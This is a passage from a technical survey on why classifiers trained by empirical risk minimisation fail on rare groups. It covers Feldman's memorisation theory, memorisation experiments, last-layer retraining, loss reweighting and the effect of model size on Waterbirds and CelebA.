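| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 82% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

A group containing only subpopulations like those in the top row would have 100% training accuracy and 55% test accuracy, even if the model used no shortcut. A group of 56 photographs would fit this description if it contained about 560 subpopulations. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have called perfect training accuracy with chance test accuracy "extreme memorization".

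### The cost of not fitting an example

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each training example that a learner fails to fit. For examples that are the only one from their subpopulation, known as singletons, it states that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons misclassified},$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

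where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of subpopulations that have appeared exactly once. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that have appeared twice, three times and so on. The proof relies on labels being independent of frequencies. Misclassifying a subpopulation whose label is already known therefore adds its expected frequency to the error, with nothing gained in return.

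Misclassifying singletons can increase the error substantially. Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$ (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training examples are then singletons, and each one misclassified adds about $0.47/n$ to the error. With ten equally likely labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that guesses on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

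A learner also has to memorise examples that turn out to be useless. Suppose half the data comes from subpopulations of frequency $1/n$ and half from subpopulations of frequency $1/n^2$. Fitting the only example from a subpopulation of frequency $1/n$ helps with new data, but a subpopulation of frequency $1/n^2$ will almost never appear again. Only about 27% of these single examples come from the more common kind of subpopulation, but the learner cannot tell which ones, so it has to fit them all to avoid missing the useful ones. Feldman extends the result to data with some wrong labels, where fitting a single example still helps if its observed label is more likely to be correct than any other label.

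These results treat all members of a subpopulation as identical, which is unrealistic for photographs. Fitting one photograph helps with others in its subpopulation only if the learner's predictions for them change too. Feldman calls this coupling and measures it with a number $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the added test error from each unfitted singleton. At $\lambda_1 = 1$, the learner's predictions for a new member have the same distribution as its predictions for the training example, while at $\lambda_1 = 0$, fitting the example guarantees nothing about new members.

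Feldman proved that coupling is nearly complete for linear classifiers with at least half the maximum margin, provided that inputs from the same subpopulation point in similar directions and are nearly orthogonal to those from other subpopulations. He expects neural networks to show some coupling too, but did not prove it.

In this model, a difference in group size alone can also produce a difference in accuracy. In one of Feldman's examples, two groups are equally difficult, each with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow the same Zipf distribution. The lowest possible error is 1.8% for the larger group, which has 50,000 training examples, and 11.3% for the smaller group, which has 10,000.

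### Memorisation and the generalisation gap

Feldman's definition of memorisation makes the same comparison as Bayat and colleagues' self-influence, but with the probability of a correct answer in place of the model's confidence:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S\setminus i)}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Here $A(S)$ is the training algorithm applied to the dataset $S$, $S \setminus i$ is the same dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities are taken over random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' definition for linear models, this one applies to any learner.

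For a model trained without example $i$, that example is effectively a test example. Averaged over examples and random datasets, memorisation therefore equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, apart from the tiny effect of having one fewer training example. The same holds within a single group, so an ERM network with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy on waterbirds on land should have an average memorisation score of about 0.4 on the 56 training photographs. This follows from the definition of memorisation, whatever caused the gap, so high scores in a rare group do not favour this explanation over the others.

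### Removing the memorised examples

A better test is whether memorised examples improve predictions for new ones. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the training data. They calculated a memorisation score for each training example by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They used the same networks to measure how much each training example affected accuracy on each test example.

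On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, even though they included outliers and wrongly labelled images. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image. They then retrained without any of the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set:

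| CIFAR-100 test images | Trained on everything | Trained without the paired images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 paired images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed training images therefore helped with a few similar test images and made little difference elsewhere, as Feldman's model predicts for rare subpopulations.

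Some pairs are artefacts of how the dataset was put together. When one training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources. Networks trained without the partner images still classified 45% of the paired test images correctly, compared with 1% by chance. They evidently learned a good deal about these subpopulations from other training images, so the model's extreme case, in which a learner has no information about a subpopulation until it has seen a member, does not apply here.

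Feldman and Zhang also tried to save time by training one network on all the data and then refitting only its last layer on each subset. This method found 38 examples with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The network had already memorised the examples in the layers that compute its features.

Later work confirms that memorisation can help or harm. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image an extra random label and added a small output layer to predict it. They penalised the network's features whenever this layer succeeded, to discourage features that identify individual images. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suspect that memorisation helps when the training data contain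 too few examples of some kinds, but the two experiments also used different architectures, which may explain part of the difference.

### Memorising irrelevant detail

With so few examples, a learner may have to store more than labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* by Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) describes a task in which each example is a string of $d$ bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of certain bits, and the rest are random. The learner must name the cluster that a new string comes from.

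A learner with many strings from a cluster can identify the bits that never change and discard the others. With only one string, it cannot distinguish the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues proved that, when a large share of the training examples are singletons, any learner close to the lowest possible error must store a constant fraction of all $nd$ bits in its training set. Much of this information is irrelevant to the task. For some of their tasks, a far smaller model would be nearly as accurate, but the learner would need more data to find it.

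The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent of each other, which simplifies real images and text considerably. In experiments on artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered singleton training examples from trained logistic regression models and neural networks, using only the models' outputs. Storing irrelevant details of a rare photograph is therefore not in itself a sign that a model learned badly.

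### The square-root rule

Classical learning theory roughly predicts how the gap depends on a group's size. For a model fixed in advance, the average loss on $n_g$ random examples typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. Training selects a model for its low loss on those examples, so a trained model's gap is usually larger. Standard bounds account for this with a term that measures the model's flexibility, and for many restricted kinds of model this term also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

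These bounds are vacuous for networks that can fit random labels, so they do not justify the rule there. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless used the rule as a heuristic to improve group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the training loss of the worst group instead of the average. Their group-adjusted version minimises

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

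where $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The best value for Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. Training therefore has to push the smallest group's loss lower to compensate. The adjustment would make no difference to ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

Before adding the adjustment, Sagawa and colleagues measured the gaps of a group DRO network trained on Waterbirds with 10,000 times the usual penalty on large weights. The gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group, with 56 photographs, and 1.0 points for the largest, with about 3,500. The square-root rule predicts a ratio of

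$$\sqrt{3500/56} \approx 7.9,$$

about half the measured 15.4. Starting from the largest group's gap, the rule would give the smallest group a gap of about 8 points. Sampling error in the smallest group's test accuracy is only about 1.4 points, so it cannot explain the difference.

The rule is also meant for loss, not accuracy, and it assumes the same constant for every group. If waterbirds on land are harder to learn than landbirds on land, for instance because the background is misleading, their gap will exceed the prediction. The mismatch is much larger for ERM. If the network Kumar trained to convergence fitted every training photograph, its gaps were 42.7 points for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, a ratio of about 140.

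The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. These gains support giving small groups extra weight, but they are weak evidence for the square root itself, because other adjustments that grow as groups shrink might have worked as well.

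In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) use a more flexible formula for a group's test error:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

The first term depends on the group's own size and the second on the size of the whole training set. The last term is an error that more data cannot remove, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ are estimated from the data. Unlike the square-root rule, the formula accounts for the way examples from one group can reduce another group's error. It also implies that adding examples from other groups never increases a group's error.

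In some datasets, a group's size predicts the model's accuracy on it poorly. In MultiNLI, for example, Liu and colleagues' ERM models did worse on the larger group of contradictions. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial to its accuracy in some cases and irrelevant in others. The paper proposes using how well the model's internal representation separates the groups to predict whether that share will matter.

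### Memorisation experiments from 2026

Recent experiments isolate memorisation by using answers that a model cannot work out. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 2,000 fictional job applications. Most examples asked for contact details that appeared in the application, but between 1% and 10% asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text.

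Memorisation was measured as the extra probability a model gave to the correct number, compared with a second model trained on different applications. The rarer these examples were, the more strongly the model memorised them. When they made up 1% of the training data, or 20 examples, memorisation was far stronger than when the model trained on those 20 alone. At 5% to 10%, including the rest of the data made little difference.

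The difference at 1% came from when training stopped. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. For models trained only on favourite numbers, that version came after one pass through the data, since there was nothing general to learn. On the mixed dataset, the model kept improving on the majority for several more passes, and each pass was another chance to memorise the minority. When the answers in the 1% followed an easy rule, the model memorised almost nothing.

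A large majority can therefore increase memorisation of a rare group without supplying any shortcut. But the experiment is an extreme case, because no amount of data would help a model predict a new applicant's favourite number. With more photographs of waterbirds on land, a model could at least learn more about what those birds have in common.

A second experiment tested how memorising networks classify new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 images, giving each network the same set of random labels but different starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions were confident but differed between networks, and their accuracy was near chance.

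Away from the memorised images, a network's predictions depended on its starting weights. If every network had instead given a new image the label of its nearest training image, using the same measure of distance, the networks would have agreed. This does not rule out the coupling in Feldman's model, because similar images in a real subpopulation share a label, while random labelling gives them conflicting ones.

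However, the networks needed to see each randomly labelled image fewer times when there were more of them to memorise, so they were not storing each label independently. Attri and Guth's fitted curve implies that reaching 95% training accuracy takes about 59 passes through the data with 3,125 images but 36 with 50,000. They could not identify the reason.

Their method could also help explain failures on rare groups. If several networks trained on Waterbirds disagreed about new images of waterbirds on land, a lack of data would be the more likely cause. If they agreed on the wrong answer, a shared shortcut would be more likely.

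### Where this view and the shortcut views disagree

The main disagreement is over whether memorising an example helps a model classify new members of the same group. It helps in Feldman's model, because members of a subpopulation resemble each other and the learner treats them alike, but not in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, where the noise that identifies one example is unrelated to the noise in any other, even in the same group. For example, a network that memorises a photograph by the shape of the bird's bill may recognise similar birds, but one that memorises it by a branch in the corner will not.

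Memorising examples may also help a model outside the subpopulation they come from. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that, in a linear setting, a model can correctly classify a new combination of rare features after memorising examples of each feature separately. In their experiments with neural networks on simple data, this ability depended on the architecture.

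The views also differ on whether limiting memorisation would help rare groups. In the two-group example above, Feldman calculated that preventing a learner from memorising any label with a score above 0.5 raises the error by at least 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. If memorisation instead lets a network keep using a shortcut, limiting it could help the rare group, provided the network must still fit that group during training. The views also imply opposite effects from discarding majority examples, which researchers have tested by subsampling.

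A lack of data cannot by itself explain accuracy far below chance, such as the 1.8% in Delzer and Bender's brightness task. Feldman's model can account for this if the learner guesses the label of an unfamiliar subpopulation from others that resemble it, but then the learner is using that resemblance as a shortcut.

The two kinds of explanation can also work together. The Waterbirds training set has more than 1,000 images of waterbirds on water, so a network that did not use the background would have plenty of examples for learning to recognise a waterbird on land. The 56 images of waterbirds on land are too few only if the network processes them differently from the other waterbird images, as it would if it relied on the background.

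## Fourth view: the last layer misuses good features

The fourth explanation is that an ERM network learns to recognise the bird but gives the background too much weight when it chooses a label. An image network first turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer is a linear classifier that combines them into a score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b.$$

If the features describe both the bird and the background, the problem is in the weights $w$. Changing only $w$ should then fix the network, and researchers have mostly tested this explanation by doing so.

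### Two repairs after training

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argued in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that in some settings the bias is confined to the last layer and systematically shifts the scores of rare groups. They plotted the features of ERM networks in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar examples close together, and found that each group clustered reasonably well. Two groups with the same background differ only in the bird, so separate clusters for them mean that the features contain information about the bird. A t-SNE plot does not measure how accurately a linear classifier could use that information.

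Their first repair keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer, for example after discarding examples from the larger groups. The second keeps the whole network and moves the threshold that separates the two labels. Instead of answering "waterbird" whenever $s(x) > 0$, the corrected network does so when

$$s(x) > t_{a(x)},$$

where the threshold $t$ depends on the background $a(x)$.

Suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the score and a landbird subtracts 1, while a water background adds 2 and a land background subtracts 2. On land, waterbirds score −1 and landbirds score −3, so the network classifies them all as landbirds. A threshold of −2 would separate the two kinds of bird perfectly on land, and a threshold of 2 would do the same on water.

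Adjusting the thresholds requires knowing the background of every new photograph, which retraining the last layer does not. The thresholds also have to be chosen on data outside the training set, because a perfectly fitted model scores every training example on the correct side of zero, so no threshold appears to need moving. Menon and colleagues used validation data and found that both repairs were competitive with methods that change the training itself.

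The assumption that bird and background contribute separately to the score is roughly true of real networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a Waterbirds network each bird without its background and each background without its bird. The two scores added up to approximately the full photograph's score. A background therefore shifts the score by a similar amount whichever bird is in front of it, and a threshold can cancel that shift.

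Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a simpler correction from research on rare classes, learning a single multiplier for each class's score. Worst-group accuracy was only 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, lower than for their unmodified networks. The same multiplier applies to waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) had more success with a scaling designed to protect the worst groups. The scaling made ERM networks more robust on both datasets, and when the last layer had already been retrained, it beat the competing methods in most comparisons.

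### Last-layer retraining, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues developed the first repair into a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network by ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set.
2. Take a separate set of examples with group labels, in their case the validation set. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
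3. Run these examples through the network and record the inputs to its last layer, which are 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50. Rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one from scratch by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random samples of the larger groups, and average the weights.

The balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, far fewer than the number of features. Step 4 therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Its strength was chosen by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

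| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining does not change the features, so the old last layer was evidently failing to use useful information in them. On three of the datasets, average accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points because the new layer relies less on the shortcut, which helps on the common groups. Retraining roughly matched group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

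The settings used for ERM mattered much less after the last layer was retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of step size, regularisation, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. Most of the variation in worst-group accuracy therefore came from how the last layer used the features.

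The follow-up paper *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. Kirichenko and colleagues report that ERM's features were highly competitive with those of specialised methods such as group DRO. If so, much of group DRO's advantage over ERM must also come from its last layer.

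### How much of the core feature a network learns

Retraining measures what a linear classifier can extract from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds networks directly by removing the background. They trained networks on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of photographs, and another on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

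| Training images | Tested on ordinary photographs | Tested on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds without a background almost as well as the others. The network in the last row was trained without any backgrounds, so it cannot have learned a misleading one, but it scored only slightly higher on ordinary photographs than the network trained on the standard mixture. Some of the errors on rare groups, which are usually attributed to misleading backgrounds, may therefore come from clutter and unfamiliar scenery.

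They also reversed the task, so that the background determined the label and the bird was the shortcut. With a 95% match between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. These networks used the bird as a shortcut, so a general tendency to rely on backgrounds does not fully explain the failure on Waterbirds.

All of those networks were pretrained on ImageNet. To test networks that weren't, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same kind of image as Shah and colleagues, with an easy picture joined to a harder one. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The team trained small networks from random weights, then refitted the last layer on balanced data.

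When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the refitted layer classified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Refitting still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

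A high score after refitting does not prove that the network learned the core feature under ERM, because features learned for one kind of picture can be useful for another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by refitting networks trained only on the top halves, which reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Networks trained on complete images with a 95% or 99% match scored higher on all three tasks. Those trained with a perfect match scored clearly higher only on the digits, at 99%. On the clothes and vehicles, they had apparently learned little about the core feature, even though their training images contained it.

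Another experiment used coloured digits in five classes, where random guessing would score 20%. A small network trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% when colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, and 0% when it matched in 99.5%. Refitting the last layer raised these figures to 91.6% and 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data in which colour and class were unrelated. A network can therefore score far below chance on its worst group even when its features contain most of what it needs.

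These results narrow the conclusion that Shah and colleagues' experiments suggested. A network can base its answers entirely on a simple feature and still represent a more complex one. But when the simple feature predicts the label perfectly and the complex one is much harder to learn, as with the vehicles, the network may hardly learn the complex one.

### Why the balanced data should be held out

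Too much weight on the background cannot by itself explain perfect training accuracy, so the features must also contain details that identify individual training photographs. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, refitting only the last layer without an example hardly ever removed the network's memorisation of it, which suggests that the features do contain such details.

This makes training examples a poor guide for the new layer. If the network fits its training set perfectly, the old last layer already satisfies

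$$y_i\,(w \cdot \phi(x_i) + b) > 0$$

for every training example, and therefore for every balanced selection of them. Enlarging its weights would take the loss on the balanced set as close to zero as anyone likes. A new layer can fit the rare examples in the same way, from the background and memorised details, so the loss gives it little reason to rely on the bird. On held-out photographs the memorised details are absent, and the background leads to errors that the new layer has to correct.

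Kirichenko and colleagues saw that the features of minority photographs the network had trained on had a visibly different distribution from those of new photographs in the same groups. The two distributions coincided when the network had not trained on those minority photographs.

They measured the effect by refitting the last layer on three kinds of balanced data. The table below gives worst-group accuracies. For the last column, they removed minority examples before training the features, then used those examples to refit the last layer.

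| Dataset | Balanced validation data | Balanced training data | Training data, minority hidden from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

On every dataset except Waterbirds, training the feature extractor without the minority examples gave better results than including them. Rare examples were more useful for choosing the last layer's weights than for training the features, where the network could memorise them. Before last-layer retraining, the networks trained without these examples scored 21.7% on the worst group in CelebA and 8.4% on the worst group in CivilComments.

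Retraining on reused training data still raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA, possibly because the penalty on the weights discouraged reliance on many small details. On CivilComments the gain was only 2 points. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) presents a method that avoids this reuse by training the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data.

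The network's loss on held-out data can also be used to find neglected examples without group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the held-out examples with the highest and lowest loss in each class. On Waterbirds and CelebA, minority examples were more common among those with high loss and majority examples among those with low loss. Loss is much less informative on a perfectly fitted training set, because nearly every example has a small loss.

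### Balance and loss weighting

Holding data out is not enough if it is as imbalanced as the training set. Earlier work had still reported gains in this case, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain them in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their results did not support their first hypothesis, that gradient descent was leading the new layer to a maximum-margin classifier that handled rare groups better. The new layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly.

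They then varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. When they were less balanced, worst-group accuracy tended to fall. They attribute the earlier gains to rebalancing hidden in the methods, such as using a better balanced validation set.

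The same experiment supports the fourth view in another way. Retraining only the last layer on data with a given balance produced worst-group accuracy very similar to that of a whole network trained by ERM on data with that balance. If imbalanced training had badly damaged the features, the retrained networks should have done worse. However, all of these networks were pretrained, so they may have had good features from the start.

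Instead of discarding examples, one can weight the loss. Reweighting does not change the final fit of linear classifiers that can fit their data perfectly, but the last layer often cannot fit held-out data perfectly. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) worked out the best weight for this case, using two classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means. The minority class has share $\pi_+$ and the majority class $\pi_-$, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples.

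The usual choice is to weight minority examples by $\pi_-/\pi_+$, so that both classes count equally in total. With squared loss, and in the limit of many features and examples, the two classes have equal error at the larger weight

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

If raising the weight always helps the minority and hurts the majority, this weight also minimises the error on the worse class. For example, with a minority share of 20% and one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give both classes an error of about 5.5% at the best weight. Without weighting, the minority's error would be about 9.4%. Subsampling would give both classes an error of about 9.1%, because it discards 60% of the data.

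The formula holds only when $\delta < 2\pi_+$. Beyond that point, the minority class has the higher error no matter how large its weight is. Stromberg and colleagues tested the general pattern on CelebA photographs, with straight hair as the label. The minority class needed a larger weight when they used fewer retraining images.

This theory covers rare classes and doesn't include a shortcut, but it suggests why weighting can fail on rare groups. With roughly 20,000 images in the CelebA validation set and 2,048 features in a ResNet-50, $\delta$ is about 0.1, while $2\pi_+$ is only 0.02 because blond men are about 1% of the data. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 67.7% by drawing examples from each group equally often, which has much the same effect as weighting, and 88.3% by subsampling. The two versions also differed in their penalties and optimisers, so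 $\delta$ may not fully explain the gap.

### How much the evidence depends on pretraining

A pretrained ResNet-50 has already learned from more than a million ImageNet images, which include dozens of kinds of bird, before it is trained on Waterbirds. ERM may therefore only need to preserve features that are already good. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by removing either the pretraining or the ERM training on the dataset itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

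| Source of the features | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, retrained | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then ERM on the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ERM on the dataset, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the positive result depends almost entirely on pretraining. A new last layer trained on unmodified ImageNet features comes within about 4 points of the full method. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy from far below chance to just above it, and average accuracy is 62.6%. The network did not learn to recognise the birds well from the 4,795 training photographs, so the last layer had few useful features to reweight.

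CelebA gives stronger support. After the last layer was retrained, features learned from random weights were nearly as good as those that started from ImageNet, and clearly better than ImageNet features alone. The network therefore learned about hair colour during ERM training on CelebA, even though its original last layer misclassified most blond men. But CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, and hair colour is a fairly simple feature. The experiments with digits and clothes also worked without pretraining, again with simple core features. Kirichenko and colleagues used only pretrained BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments, so those results don't show what ERM would have learned without pretraining.

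Even with extensive training data, the last layer may be only part of the problem. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's class in 21.4% of the cases where it chose either the shape's or the texture's class. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Either most of the preference for texture lies in the features, or a new linear layer cannot easily undo it.

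### Very small datasets

Delzer and Bender's networks were not pretrained and had little training data. Retraining is also harder with so little data, because the smallest group limits the size of every group in the balanced set. Each minority group has 8 training images, so a balanced set drawn from the training set has at most 32 images. A balanced set drawn from the validation set has at most 8 images in total.

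Delzer and Bender warn that so few images may not represent their groups, in which case retraining might not improve generalisation. They also advise setting data aside for the last layer before training begins, since reusing training images reduces the benefit. With so few rare examples, this would leave even fewer for learning the features. In their comparison, last-layer retraining and group DRO generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the network's decisions.

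The most consistent of those methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates altered copies of training images that change the network's prediction. A person or a reliable model then identifies the copies in which only the shortcut has changed. These copies are added to the training set with their original labels, and the network is trained again. This gives the network many new minority examples and can change its features as well as its last layer. The method's advantage over last-layer retraining therefore does not show whether the network had lacked minority examples or good features.

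The fourth view would be wrong about a network if a new last layer, fitted to plenty of balanced held-out data, still did poorly on the rare groups, while a network trained on the same number of images without the shortcut did well. This already happens with the cars and trucks when the shortcut is perfect. Researchers could run the same test on Delzer and Bender's asymmetric CelebA Smiling network, which labelled every training image correctly but only 1.0% of new images from its worst group.

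The test set for that task has 4,850 images per group. Half of them would be plenty to fit a new last layer, and the other half could measure its accuracy. If the accuracy were high, and much higher than the same procedure achieved on a network with random weights, it would mean that the original network had learned to recognise smiles and lacked only the data to correct its last layer. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the features contained little usable information about smiles, so no reweighting of them could have fixed the errors on the rare groups.

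## Whether perfect fitting or model size is to blame

The four explanations imply different effects on rare groups when a network is made larger or is prevented from fitting its training data perfectly. If a network can keep using a shortcut only because it memorises the exceptions, preventing it from memorising them should improve its accuracy on new exceptions. If rare groups have too few examples, a network that fails to fit those examples should do worse. If the last layer causes the poor accuracy, size should matter mainly through its effect on the quality of the features.

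Larger networks fit their training data more easily, so size and fit usually change together. Researchers can separate them with a strong penalty on large weights, which stops even a large network from fitting the data perfectly.

### Larger models trained with reweighting

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of image models. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network at widths from 1 to 96, where a wider network computes more features in each layer. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random features of its output. They trained models of every size with ERM and with reweighting. The table gives error on the worst test group, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

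| Dataset | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, models with zero training error | ERM, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The small models with the lowest error on the worst test group had not fitted their training data perfectly. On CelebA, the best was the smallest network, which misclassified 12.4% of the worst training group. On Waterbirds, the best was a model with 90 random features, which misclassified 17.7%. As the models grew, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but error on the worst test group rose. Anyone choosing a model size by average accuracy would therefore have picked a model that did badly on rare groups.

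The last two columns are similar. Making the reweighted models larger removed most of the benefit of reweighting, so they did roughly as badly on the worst group as ERM models, small or large. Small ERM models already did badly on that group, probably because the shortcut improves average accuracy whether or not a model can memorise, as it did in the simulation with 3,000 points. Larger ERM models had lower average error, as low as 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, but did not do better on the worst group.

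### Larger models trained by ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ERM alone with a much wider range of networks. They varied the depth of ResNets (from 18 to 152 layers) and of VGG, an older family of image networks. They also varied the width of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and both the depth and width of BERT. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, they used a second CelebA task, predicting whether a person is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut.

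They trained each network until its average training accuracy was at or near 100% and kept the training settings the same within each series of network sizes. To check that the trends were consistent, they reshuffled the training, validation and test data and trained again. The table shows how worst-group test error changed as the networks grew.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CelebA, both tasks |
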